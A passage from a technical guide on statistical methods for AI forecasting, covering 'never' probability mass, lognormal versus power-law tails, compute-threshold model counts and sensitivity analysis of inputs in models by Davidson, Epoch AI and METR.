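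The right method is to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median of the products. Multiplying the two medians gives only a rough estimate, because the medians may come from different experts. Suppose three experts give an 80%, 60% and 90% chance that an event happens before 2100, and a 30%, 50% and 70% chance that it happens by 2050 if it happens before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 24%, 30% and 63%, with a median of 30%.

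The 20% also combines "never" with "after 2100", and the panel's answers don't show how much belongs to each. A lognormal distribution for the waiting time from 2026, with a median of 31 years and 80% of its probability before 2100, matches all four overall chances to within about a year. It gives "never" zero probability and puts half of the remaining 20% before about 2142. Another distribution could match the same four points and make the whole 20% a permanent "never". The choice between them matters a great deal, but only for forecasts that extend past 2100.

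Fitting software usually determines by default whether a forecast allows for the event never happening. Atkinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities, to each of several published forecasts of AGI. The combined curve reaches 89% by 2100 and 90% in 2104. The cumulative probability of every gamma distribution approaches 100% over time, so this method turns a forecaster's "probably never" into "very late". To keep the possibility of never, the modeler has to set its probability first and fit the distribution only to the remaining probability.

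The probability assigned to "never" should also grow as time passes without an arrival. If the panel is right that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and it hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it won't arrive before 2100 rises from 20% to 0.2/0.6, or 33%. If it still hasn't arrived by 2065, that chance would be 50%. A forecaster who keeps the 20% fixed each year is leaving out the same update that justified cutting the low end of the requirement.

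### Means and medians with never mass

An event that may never happen has no mean date. To compute an average, a modeler has to assign a year to the runs in which the event never happens, and the average depends on the year chosen. If these are 20% of runs, assigning them 2200 instead of 2100 makes the average 20 years later, and assigning them 3000 instead of 2100 makes it 180 years later.

Davidson's simulation gives a mean year of about 2051 for full automation, although 11% of its runs don't get there before 2100. The published quantiles imply a mean of about 2052 if we count those runs as 2100, and about 2046 if we leave them out. The published mean therefore seems to come from clipping those runs to 2100, in which case it would change if the simulation ran past that year.

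A median date still exists as long as the probability of never is below 50%, but forecasters have to state whether it is conditional on arrival. Cotra's 2020 median for advanced AI, 2052, counts the runs without an arrival, while the panel's median of 2050 excludes them. With those runs included, the panel's median is 2057, five years later than Cotra's instead of two years earlier, though the two define the event differently.

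The median also depends on when the period ends. A single forecast, the lognormal that matches the panel's answers, has a median of 2046 given arrival before 2075, 2050 given arrival before 2100, and 2055 given arrival before 2200.

Some outputs have to be conditional. A run in which AGI never arrives has no takeoff to measure, so *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical summary of Davidson's model, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years "conditional on AGI happening before 2100". This condition excludes the runs with the highest requirements for AGI, where takeoff could last longest, so the median is shorter than it would be if every run continued until AGI arrived.

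The same summary gives a median arrival date of 2045, compared with 2043 in the results above. Excluding the runs without an arrival can't explain the difference, because that would move 2043 earlier, to about 2041. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the inputs. Comparing the chance of arrival by a fixed year, such as 2040, avoids ambiguity about whether runs without an arrival are included, because that probability counts every run.

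## Telling a lognormal from a power-law tail with few data

A bound sets where a distribution ends, but the modeler must also choose how quickly the probability falls before that point. For quantities that vary over orders of magnitude, such as the damage from AI incidents or the compute developers put into different models, the usual choice is between a lognormal and a power law. Both can fit the same data about equally well, yet their probabilities for an extreme event can differ by a factor of a hundred.

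### What the choice changes

The survival function of a quantity gives the chance that it exceeds a value x. For a lognormal, it is

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal, μ is the natural logarithm of the median and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For a power law that starts at a minimum m, it is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−(α − 1)).

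A power-law tail with exponent α has a density proportional to x^(−α). Under a power law, each tenfold increase in x divides the probability of exceeding x by the same factor, whereas under a lognormal that factor grows as x increases.

Suppose the median loss from an AI incident is $1 million and the 90th percentile is $10 million. The lognormal with these percentiles has a σ of 1.80. Under the power law with the same percentiles, the chance of exceeding x falls from 50% to 10% as x rises tenfold, so each tenfold increase divides that chance by five. Therefore α − 1 is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70, and the minimum loss is $0.37 million.

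| Loss ($ million) | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 10 |
| 99th percentile | 65 | 270 |
| 99.9th percentile | 260 | 7,300 |
| 99.99th percentile | 800 | 196,000 |
| Mean | 5 | Infinite |
| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 0.006% | 0.4% |

If there are 50 such incidents a year, the chance that at least one costs more than $1 billion is 0.3% under the lognormal and 18% under the power law. Both distributions match everything the modeler knew about ordinary incidents, but an insurer or regulator would respond very differently to those two probabilities.

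A power law has an infinite mean when α is 2 or less, and an infinite variance when α is 3 or less. Real losses can't be infinite, so a modeler who needs an average has to add a cap, and the cap largely determines that average. If the power law's draws above $100 billion count as $100 billion, the mean loss is about $52 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion doubles the mean to $105 million.

A modeler can also choose a power law without noticing, because a power law for x is an exponential distribution for the logarithm of x. The metalog fitted earlier to the logarithm of a compute requirement has a power-law upper tail in FLOP, with an α of about 1.2, which is why its mean was infinite.

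### How each tail arises

The process that generates a quantity can give a reason to expect a lognormal or a power-law tail. Mitzenmacher's *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* reviews the main candidate processes and finds that very small changes to a process can change the resulting distribution from one to the other.

A lognormal comes from multiplying many independent factors, as described earlier for training compute. The loss from a data breach might be lognormal if it is roughly the number of systems affected, times the records on each, times the cost per record, and each of those depends on further factors.

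Adding a floor to the same process produces a power law. In economist David Champernowne's 1950s model of incomes, everyone's income changes by a random factor each period but can't fall below a minimum. In Mitzenmacher's version, income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, except that an income at the minimum stays there instead of halving. Eventually, as many people move up from each level as fall back to it. Since falling is twice as likely as rising, each level holds half as many people as the one below. The chance of an income of at least x is m/x, where m is the minimum, so α is 2.

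Without the floor, the distribution of incomes never stabilizes. After 90 periods, the median income has halved 30 times, the standard deviation of base-2 log income is about 9, and the distribution is close to lognormal.

Preferential attachment also gives a power law. In a simple model of the web, each new page links to one existing page, chosen half the time at random and half the time with probability proportional to the number of links it has already received. Popular pages therefore attract more links, and the share of pages with at least k links eventually falls as 1/k². Udny Yule used this kind of argument in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species.

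Random growth that stops at a random time can also produce a power law. Suppose the damage from each self-spreading attack doubles every day until defenders stop it, and they stop half of the remaining attacks each day. Whenever x doubles, the chance that an attack's damage exceeds x halves, so the survival function is proportional to 1/x. Similarly, if companies' computing budgets grow by random factors and the companies' ages vary widely, the lognormal distributions at each age can combine into one with a power-law tail.

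Mitzenmacher suggests that power laws may be the more robust model, because either a floor or a random stopping time is enough to produce one. But a plausible mechanism isn't necessarily the right one. Benoit Mandelbrot derived the power law in word frequencies by assuming that language conveys as much information as possible for the effort required. The psychologist George Miller then showed that a monkey hitting keys at random would also produce a power law.

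### Why a log-log plot can't settle it

On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law's survival function and density are straight lines. Researchers have often treated a roughly straight line as evidence of a power law, but a wide lognormal can look straight too. The slope of its density on such a plot is

−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²,

which changes by 2.3/σ² for each order of magnitude. If the standard deviation is 3 OOM, σ is 6.9, and the slope changes by only 0.15 over three orders of magnitude. Few data sets could reveal such a slight bend.

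With a σ of 1.80, as in the AI incidents example, the slope changes by 0.7 per order of magnitude. This change would be easy to see with enough large losses, but they are rare. Suppose 1,000 incidents follow the lognormal exactly, and a modeler fits a power law to the 100 or so that cost more than $10 million. The best fit has an α of 2.18.

| Loss above ($ million) | Expected number under the lognormal | Expected number under the fitted power law |
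|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 29 | 27 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Between $10 million and $100 million, the two columns differ by less than the random variation in such counts. They differ clearly only where the modeler expects about one observation or none.

Comparing the likelihood of the data under each distribution is more precise. In this example, each loss above $10 million multiplies the odds in favour of the true lognormal by about 1.011 on average. A hundred such losses typically give odds of about 3 to 1, and about 260 give odds of 20 to 1. A modeler who used only the top 1% of incidents would need about 750 of them, or 75,000 incidents in total, to reach the same odds. These figures assume the modeler already knows the lognormal's parameters, so a real comparison would usually need more data.

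### The Clauset, Shalizi and Newman method

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a procedure to replace the straight-line test. It has four steps:

1. Choose where the tail starts. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the modeler tries different values of m and fits a power law to the data above each one. The best m is the one with the smallest maximum gap between the data's cumulative curve and the fitted one.
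2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which selects the α that makes the data most probable. With n observations xᵢ above m, the estimate is α = 1 + n/Σ ln(xᵢ/m), and its standard error is about (α − 1)/√n.
3. Test the fit by simulation. The modeler generates many artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above m and resemble the real data below it, then repeats the first two steps on each. If no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real data, the modeler rejects the power law.
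4. Compare the power law with a lognormal fitted to the same tail. The modeler adds up the logarithms of the ratio of the two densities at each observation. The sign of the total shows which distribution fits better, and a test shows whether the total is far enough from zero to rule out chance.

The fourth step is necessary because passing the third shows only that the data could have come from a power law, and a lognormal might fit just as well. The fourth step also allows for the answer "undecided", which matters a great deal with small samples. When Clauset and colleagues ran the comparison on artificial data without the significance test, it chose the wrong distribution too often. With the test, wrong answers fell to a few per thousand, even for fairly small samples.

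Estimating α by drawing a line through a histogram can be very inaccurate. On 10,000 artificial observations with a true α of 2.5, line-fitting gave 1.4 or 1.2, depending on the histogram's bar widths, while maximum likelihood gave 2.50. The error is serious because a power law has a finite mean when α is 2.5 but not when it is 1.4. The error estimates from line-fitting were also small, so a user would have had no sign of the problem.

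Maximum likelihood is still unreliable with few data, because a single loss can determine whether the estimated mean is finite. Suppose a modeler has five losses above $1 million: 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20. The logarithms add up to 5.66, so α is 1 + 5/5.66, or 1.88, with a standard error of 0.39. This estimate implies an infinite mean. Without the largest loss, α would be 2.5 and the mean would be $3 million.

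### How many observations the method needs

Clauset and colleagues give different sample sizes for different parts of the task:

- About 50 observations are enough for a reliable estimate of α if the modeler already knows where the tail starts.
- Finding the start of the tail takes about 1,000 observations above it in their tests, which they designed to be difficult. A sharper change at the start would need fewer.
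- With 100 observations or fewer, their simulation test couldn't reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

They then applied the method to 24 real data sets that people had claimed follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. The power law passed the simulation test in 17 of them, but they considered it truly convincing in only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*.

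The direct comparison between the power law and a lognormal was decisive at the paper's 10% level in only 6 of the 24 data sets. Five favoured the lognormal: forest fires, earthquakes, telephone calls, visits to websites and links to websites. The sixth, the sizes of files sent over the web, favoured the power law, although it fitted badly.

The number of observations in the tail largely explains which data sets gave a decisive result. All five with more than 3,500 did, but of the 19 with fewer, only forest fires did. This pattern from one collection of data isn't a general rule, because the number needed depends on how much the true distribution differs from the alternative. But it suggests that a modeler with fifty or a hundred large incidents shouldn't expect to be able to tell a lognormal from a power law using the data alone.

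Some of the undecided cases resemble the harms that AI forecasters worry about:

| Data set | Observations | In the tail | Estimated α (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in terrorist attacks, 1968 to 2006 | 9,101 | 547 | 2.4 (0.2) |
| Customers affected by US blackouts, 1984 to 2002 | 211 | 59 | 2.3 (0.3) |
| Battle deaths in wars relative to population, 1816 to 1980 | 115 | 70 | 1.7 (0.2) |

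For blackouts, two standard errors below the estimated exponent is 1.7, and a power law has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 2. So if blackout sizes follow a power law, eighteen years of data aren't enough to tell whether their mean is finite. Records of AI incidents are much newer, and the technology changes so fast that losses from five years ago may come from a different distribution.

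In nine of the 24 data sets, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure power law. With the cut-off, probabilities follow a power law up to a certain size and then fall much faster. A pure power law may therefore overstate the probability of the most extreme events even where it describes moderately large ones well.

### The dispute over scale-free networks

*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) is the largest test of the method. It used 928 data sets, including social, biological and technological networks, to test a claim many researchers had made since 1999, that most real networks are scale-free. In a scale-free network, the number of connections per node follows a power law, so a few hubs have far more connections than most nodes.

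The lognormal fitted better in 48% of the networks that Broido and Clauset tested and the power law in 12%, while the comparison was inconclusive for the other 40%. Only 4% of the networks met the strictest definition of scale-free, and 49% didn't meet even the weakest. The comparison gave the power law an advantage, because they chose the start of each tail to suit the power law and then fitted the lognormal to the same observations.

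Several papers disputed the conclusion. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) uses a broader definition, which only requires the distribution to approach a power law for very large values, and finds that scale-free networks "are not rare". *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) proposes a tail that deviates from a strict power law in a specified way, arguing that this is more realistic. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares the distribution of connections in smaller and larger samples of a network, and finds that many networks change as a scale-free network of limited size should. It also cites work showing that the standard maximum-likelihood method can wrongly reject a power law when observations are correlated.

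Holme (2019) argues in *Rare and everywhere* that clearer terminology would remove much of the controversy. This seems right, because the two sides mostly tested different claims. Broido and Clauset asked whether a power law describes the tail of the data, while the broader definition concerns a limit that no finite network reaches.

The broader definition doesn't help a forecaster much, because a distribution can approach a power law in the limit and still differ from it at the 99.9th percentile, which may be the value the forecaster needs. The objection about correlated observations is more relevant. If one software flaw causes thirty incidents at different companies, the thirty losses carry much less information than thirty independent ones, and both the simulation test and the likelihood comparison will overstate the certainty of their results.

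### How many AI models will exceed a compute threshold

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify AI models that might pose systemic risks. The number of models a threshold like this will cover depends on the upper tail of the distribution of compute across models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts these numbers to 2028. It uses Epoch AI's data on notable models to project how releases will be distributed over training compute, then counts the models above each threshold. The paper finds it unclear which family of distributions fits the data. Instead of choosing one, it fits a straight line on log-log axes to the way developers divide compute among models of different sizes.

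That avoids choosing a distribution family by name, but a straight line on those axes is still a power law. If the compute going to all models up to size x grows in proportion to x^k, the density of models at size x is proportional to x^(k−2), up to the largest model. For example, k = 0.5 gives α = 1.5. The method is reasonable if the pattern holds near the largest models, where data are scarcest.

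The paper also tests replacing an input's lognormal distribution with a uniform one, which lowers the median number of models above 1e25 FLOP in 2028 from 165 to 137, or by 17%. The change is noticeable but wouldn't alter the conclusion that the threshold will cover well over a hundred models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) draws future models from a histogram instead of a formula. The histogram shows the compute of each model released from 2010 to 2024 as a fraction of the largest training run. Epoch AI describes the distribution as heavy-tailed, with a few models near the maximum and many far below it, but that description fits both a power law and a wide lognormal.

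Because every draw is a fraction of the largest run, no simulated model can exceed it. A separate forecast of investment, hardware and training time sets the size of that run. This is a sensible way to handle the tail, because budgets and chip supplies, rather than the sizes of past models, limit the largest run. Under the uncapped power law from the AI incidents example, about 4% of simulated years would include a training run at least 100 times the size that one model a year exceeds on average, and many of those runs would cost more than anyone could pay.

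The uncertainty then moves to the number of models near the maximum. Epoch AI adjusts the histogram to match an assumed number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. For 2030 it considers three scenarios:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster | Notable models released in the year | Models near the largest run | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
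| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The totals differ by a factor of almost nine, far more than the 17% difference from changing one input distribution in the other forecast. Epoch AI says the historical trend in the number of models near the maximum is weak, so here too the data are least informative about the part of the distribution that matters most.

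Some of the largest values in the data are estimates. Epoch AI notes that developers of several of the largest models disclosed too little for a direct estimate of training compute. Errors in these estimates tend to inflate the number of models above a threshold, because more models lie just below it than just above it. If the true sizes follow a power law with an α of 2, and the estimates have independent lognormal errors with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the count above any threshold in the tail is about 27% too high.

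### What to do when the data can't decide

Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for a theoretical reason to prefer one distribution when the tests are inconclusive. They warn that two distributions that look the same over the range of the data can give enormously different predictions about rare events. A modeler who picks the lognormal because the test failed to reject it makes a strong claim about those events without evidence. Murray and colleagues make an even stronger claim by using PERT distributions in their models of cyberattacks, because a PERT distribution gives zero probability to any value above its maximum.

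Keeping both tails in a mixture is better than choosing one. Each simulation run picks one of the two tails and uses it for every incident. The modeler sets the initial weights from what is known about the process, then updates them on the data with Bayes' rule. If the process gives no reason to prefer either tail and the data are three times as likely under the lognormal, the weights become 75% for the lognormal and 25% for the power law.

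The table shows how the weight on the power law changes the forecast for incidents with a median loss of $1 million and a 90th percentile of $10 million. The last column assumes 50 independent incidents a year.

| Weight on the power law | 99.9th percentile of a loss ($ million) | Chance of a loss above $1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 260 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 450 | 2% |
| 25% | 1,100 | 5% |
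| 50% | 2,700 | 9% |
| 100% | 7,300 | 18% |

Giving the power law even a 10% weight makes a billion-dollar loss about seven times as likely as under the lognormal alone. Evidence that would satisfy most researchers, such as odds of 9 to 1 for the lognormal, is therefore not enough to ignore the power law when forecasting extreme losses. But the weight makes no difference to the median or the 90th percentile in this example.

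The exponent α is also uncertain, which can matter as much as the weights. If the modeler estimates α as 1.7 from 50 observations above the 90th percentile, the standard error is 0.1. The 99.9th percentile is $22 billion with an α of 1.6 and $3 billion with an α of 1.8. Each run that uses the power law should therefore draw its own α.

The modeler should publish the result under each tail as well as the mixed figure, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of tail. For the incidents in the table, the chance of a billion-dollar loss in a year would be 0.3% if losses are lognormal and 18% if they follow a power law. With a 25% weight on the power law, the mixed forecast would be 5%.

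## Testing whether the choice changes the forecast

Switching from a lognormal to a power law can make a billion-dollar loss sixty times as likely without changing the median loss. Other changes of distribution family have no noticeable effect. A modeler can test how much the family matters for a particular input by fitting other families to the same percentiles and running the model again.

### Refitting the same percentiles

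The test has four steps:

1. List the outputs that readers will use, such as the chance of arrival within three years.
2. Fit at least three families to the percentiles the expert gave. One should stop at a bound, one should have thin tails and one should have heavier tails.
3. Run the model with each fit, leaving everything else unchanged.
4. Compare the differences with the effect of a plausible error in the percentiles themselves.

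Suppose an expert puts the 10th percentile of a compute requirement at 1e27 FLOP and the 90th at 1e33. The lognormal through these points has a standard deviation of 3/1.28, or 2.34 OOM. For the log-uniform, 6 OOM must hold 80% of the probability, so the whole range is 7.5 OOM wide and runs from 1e26.25 to 1e33.75 FLOP. The log-logistic, whose logarithm follows a logistic distribution, gives the chance that x FLOP is enough as

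1 / (1 + e^(−(log₁₀ x − 30)/s)),

where s is 3/ln 9, or 1.37. All three have a median of 1e30 FLOP.

| Output | Lognormal | Log-uniform | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 1e26 FLOP is enough | 4.4% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough | 33% | 37% | 32% |
| Chance that 1e36 FLOP is not enough | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Mean requirement | 2e36 FLOP | 3e32 FLOP | Infinite |

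Between the expert's two percentiles, the three curves differ by at most about 5 percentage points, because they all pass through the same values at both ends and in the middle. Outside that range, the expert said only that each side holds 10% of the probability, and the distribution family determines how far out that probability extends. The choice of family therefore matters most for arrival in the next year or two and for requirements so high that the system may never arrive. It also greatly affects anything that depends on the mean.

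The modeler should run the test on the finished model, after truncating each distribution to rule out amounts of compute that developers have already used. Suppose 1e26 FLOP was not enough, and effective compute grows tenfold a year from there. Truncation removes 4.4% of the lognormal, 5.1% of the log-logistic and none of the log-uniform. The chance of arrival within a year is then 5.9% for the lognormal, 5.2% for the log-logistic and 10% for the log-uniform. The log-uniform gave the lowest chance that 1e26 FLOP would be enough, but after truncation it gives the highest chance of arrival in the following year.

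Sampling noise can hide small differences between families. With 10,000 independent runs for each, the gap between 4.4% and 5.1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The modeler can reduce this error by drawing one set of random percentiles and converting each into a requirement under every family. Any difference between the runs then comes only from the choice of family, and the standard error falls below 0.1 percentage points.

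### Comparing the family with the median

An expert could easily be wrong about the median by an order of magnitude. The next table shows the results of shifting the lognormal's median by that much in each direction while keeping its width fixed, alongside the range across the three distribution families.

| Output | Median 1e29 | Median 1e30 | Median 1e31 | Range across families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
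| Chance that 1e26 FLOP is enough | 10% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 0% to 5.1% |
| Chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough | 50% | 33% | 20% | 32% to 37% |
| Chance that 1e36 FLOP is not enough | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0% to 1.2% |

An error of 1 OOM in the median changes the estimated chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough at least three times as much as the choice of distribution family does. In the tails, the two effects are about the same size. A modeler who cares mainly about the median date should therefore focus on the central estimate, while one who cares about the chance of arrival next year has to work on both the central estimate and the family.

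The revisions to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model also show how much central estimates can matter. The 70% chance by 2050 and the median of 2036 mentioned earlier seem to come from older default inputs. The last published version gives an 85% chance by 2050, a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Its change log lists faster growth in spending and algorithms, a bug fix, a lower compute requirement and the removal of a step that had made every result conditional on arrival this century, but no switch from one distribution family to another.

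### Why two forecasts gave 2% and 28%

A difference between forecasts can appear to come from an input distribution but have another cause. In 2023 Barnett, who had helped develop the Direct Approach, published a personal forecast with about a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. His distribution for the compute requirement had a median of about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. A reader pointed out that the aggressive version of Davidson's takeoff simulation had a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP and gave about a 28% chance. The reader doubted that one order of magnitude could explain a 14-fold difference, and asked what did.

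A rough calculation supports that doubt. If the simulation's requirement also had a standard deviation of 3 OOM, a 28% chance by 2030 implies that effective compute reaches about 1e29.3 FLOP by that year. Barnett thought algorithms had become about twice as efficient between 2022 and 2023, so his median equals about 1e32.3 FLOP with the 2022 algorithms that the simulation assumes. His distribution then gives a 15% chance that 1e29.3 FLOP is enough. That chance becomes 21% if the simulation's standard deviation was 2 OOM, and 11% if it was 4 OOM.

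The two distributions therefore explain about half of the gap in percentage points, but 15% is still more than seven times Barnett's figure. Working backwards also shows that the distributions don't explain the whole gap. Barnett's requirement distribution gives a 2% chance by 2030 only if effective compute that year is about 7e25 FLOP, three or four times the largest training run of 2023. At tenfold growth a year, developers would pass that level in about six months.

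Two published runs of the simulation suggest that the requirement explains even less. Epoch AI says the aggressive run differs from the standard one only in the requirement distribution, so comparing them isolates that input. Lowering the median requirement from about 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP moved the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. It also raised the chance of full automation before 2030 from about 11% to 28%, or roughly 3 percentage points per OOM. At that rate, using Barnett's median would lower the 28% only to about 24%. The effect of each OOM probably isn't constant over such a wide range, so this is a weaker check than the first.

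Barnett attributed most of the difference to the simulation leaving out coordinated delays, regulation, wars and the possibility that the model itself is wrong. He also thought robots were too unimpressive to become extremely capable within a few years. When he entered a requirement of 1e33 FLOP into Davidson's model, it gave a median of about 2032 for economic growth above 30% a year, and he added about four years for robotics.

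The definitions differed as well. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks, where "readily" allows up to a year for engineering and workflow changes. The event Barnett forecast required world output or energy use to exceed its previous peak by 30%, or the human population to fall below one billion. He considered this a lower bar than full automation, which should have made his probability higher. But the event also required AI to change the world, not just be able to, and Davidson warns that his report's measures of economic impact ignore several possible delays.

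The reader replied that there should be at least a 20% chance of no significant delay, and that doubt about the model should raise a figure as low as 2%. Multiplying the 15% above by 20% gives 3%. To get 2%, the chance of no delay would have to be about 13%. Barnett conceded that he should probably have said 3% to 6%. The main disagreement was therefore about the probability of delay, and neither forecast had a separate distribution for it.

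Part of the 2% came from the software Barnett used to draw his forecast. Its sliders made it hard to show a probability that stays very low until 2026 and then rises quickly. He had kept the early years low and so gave too little probability to 2027–2035. He first raised the chance before 2030 to 5%, then to 18%, and said the final edit mostly reflected a better compromise in drawing the curve, though it gave what he considered an unrealistically high chance of arrival before 2027. A restrictive family of distributions can substantially distort near-term probabilities even when the forecaster knows what shape they want.

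### Ranking inputs one at a time

Refitting every input in a large model takes too long, so it helps to know which ones affect the forecast most. The simplest method is to set every input to its median, move one input at a time to its 10th and then its 90th percentile, and record how much the output changes.

Suppose effective compute in the threshold model starts at 1e26 FLOP, the requirement follows the expert's distribution, and growth has a median of 1 OOM a year with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.6 and 1.67. Move each input from its 10th to its 90th percentile while holding the other at its median. Arrival changes from 1 year to 7 when the requirement moves, and from 6.7 years to 2.4 when growth moves. The requirement ranks first because its range is 6 years, compared with 4.3 for growth.

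This ranking holds only near the medians. If the requirement is at its 90th percentile, the same change in growth moves arrival from 11.7 years to 4.2, a range of 7.5 years, but at the 10th percentile the range is barely one year. How much growth matters therefore depends on the size of the requirement, and varying one input at a time from a single starting point can't show that.

METR reduces this problem in its simple model of AI research automation by fixing one input at a time and drawing the others from their distributions. It then plots the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. Two of the eight inputs, β and 1/v, have large effects. β measures how quickly software improvements get harder, and 1/v measures how slowly gains in effective compute turn into more automation. The division of research input between labor and compute has little effect because both are growing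 quickly.

The median date stays around 2034 even if β is 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1. It passes 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. At 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, concludes that later dates would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

The probability of that combination depends heavily on the distribution family. METR uses triangular distributions, with bounds of 1.5 and 4.2 for 1/v. If each distribution peaks halfway between its bounds, there is about a 10% chance that 1/v exceeds 3.6 and a 4% chance that β exceeds 0.9. Because the model draws them independently, both happen in only 0.4% of runs. Uniform distributions between the same bounds would leave both medians unchanged but raise that to about 3%, making this slow scenario about eight times as likely.

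The ranking of inputs also depends on which output is being forecast. In the AI Futures Model, the date when AI fully automates coding is very sensitive to whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, the current doubling time, and the time horizon required for full automation. The time from then to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions.

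A wide range in a sensitivity analysis can also include values that the evidence already contradicts. One of the AI Futures Model's developers made this point about METR's range of 2028 to 2049 for automated coding. There may already be evidence against the 2049 case, since the model's inputs have to reproduce how much AI has sped up research so far. It would be best to refit the other inputs to past data each time one input changes, and to discard values that allow no good fit.

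### Ranking inputs by their share of the variance

Variance-based methods vary all the inputs together. The first-order Sobol index of an input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the output and E[Y | xᵢ] is its average when xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. The index is the share of the output's variance that xᵢ explains on its own. A second measure, the total index, adds the variance that comes from xᵢ's interactions with other inputs. An input with a low first-order index and a high total index matters mainly in combination with something else.

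The usual way to estimate both indices takes n(k + 2) model runs, where k is the number of inputs and n is the size of the base sample. With n at 1,000, six inputs require 8,000 runs, and the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs require 35,000. The standard interpretation also assumes independent inputs. If two inputs are correlated, the variance they explain overlaps, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

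*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the method to a question like Forethought's about accelerating software progress. It draws six inputs independently from lognormal, log-uniform and uniform distributions, then calculates the returns to research in two ways, one based on efficiency and one on capability. A run counts as an explosion only if both results exceed 1. The results are correlated even though the inputs aren't, because both calculations divide by the growth of research inputs. A low draw for that growth therefore raises both results.

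The Sobol indices in that paper measure each input's share of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome, whether an explosion happens. This is a good choice because it ranks the inputs by their effect on the outcome being forecast. An input that changes the returns from 3 to 5 would add a lot to their variance, but it has no effect on whether they exceed 1.

### Why a variance ranking can miss the tail

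The variance of an arrival date mostly reflects ordinary runs, so an input that rarely matters can have a low sensitivity index even if it causes nearly all of the extreme outcomes.

Suppose the compute requirement is lognormal with a median of 1e32 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, and a breakthrough has a 1% chance of lowering it by 5 OOM. Effective compute starts at 1e26 FLOP and grows tenfold a year, so each OOM of required compute adds one year to the arrival date. The lognormal contributes a variance of 1.5², or 2.25, and the breakthrough contributes 5² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.25. The breakthrough accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the arrival date, so a modeler simplifying the model might remove it.

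Without the breakthrough, however, the chance of arrival within one year is 0.04%. With it, the chance is 0.54%, about thirteen times as high. Calculating the indices for the yes-or-no outcome "arrival within one year" reverses the ranking:

| Input | Share of variance in arrival date | First-order index for arrival within a year | Total index for arrival within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uncertainty about the requirement | 90% | 8% | 54% |
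| Breakthrough | 10% | 46% | 92% |

The first-order indices for early arrival add up to 54%. The rest comes from the interaction, because a breakthrough leads to arrival within a year only when the ordinary requirement is no higher than its median.

A modeler should therefore calculate the indices separately for each probability that readers will use. For rare outcomes, it may be easier to compare the inputs in the runs that produce the outcome with the inputs in all runs. In this example, 0.54% of runs give arrival within a year, and a breakthrough happens in 92% of those runs, compared with 1% of all runs.

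Most checks on published AI models have been simpler. METR calls its own analysis basic, and Epoch AI calls the parameter analysis of Davidson's model superficial. Such checks are useful for finding the inputs that move the median, but they don't justify a confident statement about the chance of arrival in the next two years.

### What to document for each input

Epoch AI sets a good example in its description of the Direct Approach model. It gives a distribution for nearly every uncertain input, says whether the numbers came from data or an internal poll, and lists its revisions by date. Forethought likewise puts its estimation methods for each main parameter next to the values it used.

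Epoch AI's main text and technical appendix give different distributions for annual growth in spending on the largest training runs. The main text gives an 80% interval of 146% to 246%. The appendix uses a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3%, which implies an 80% interval of 34% to 91%. The log of changes lists 34% to 91% as the previous interval, so the appendix apparently wasn't updated. Someone who rebuilt the model from the appendix would forecast nearly 2 OOM less compute in 2030, before the model's cap on spending takes effect. That error is larger than the 1 OOM shift tested above.

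For each input, the documentation should state:

- **Definition.** What the quantity measures, in which units, and what it multiplies in the model. A compute requirement also needs the year of the algorithms it assumes.
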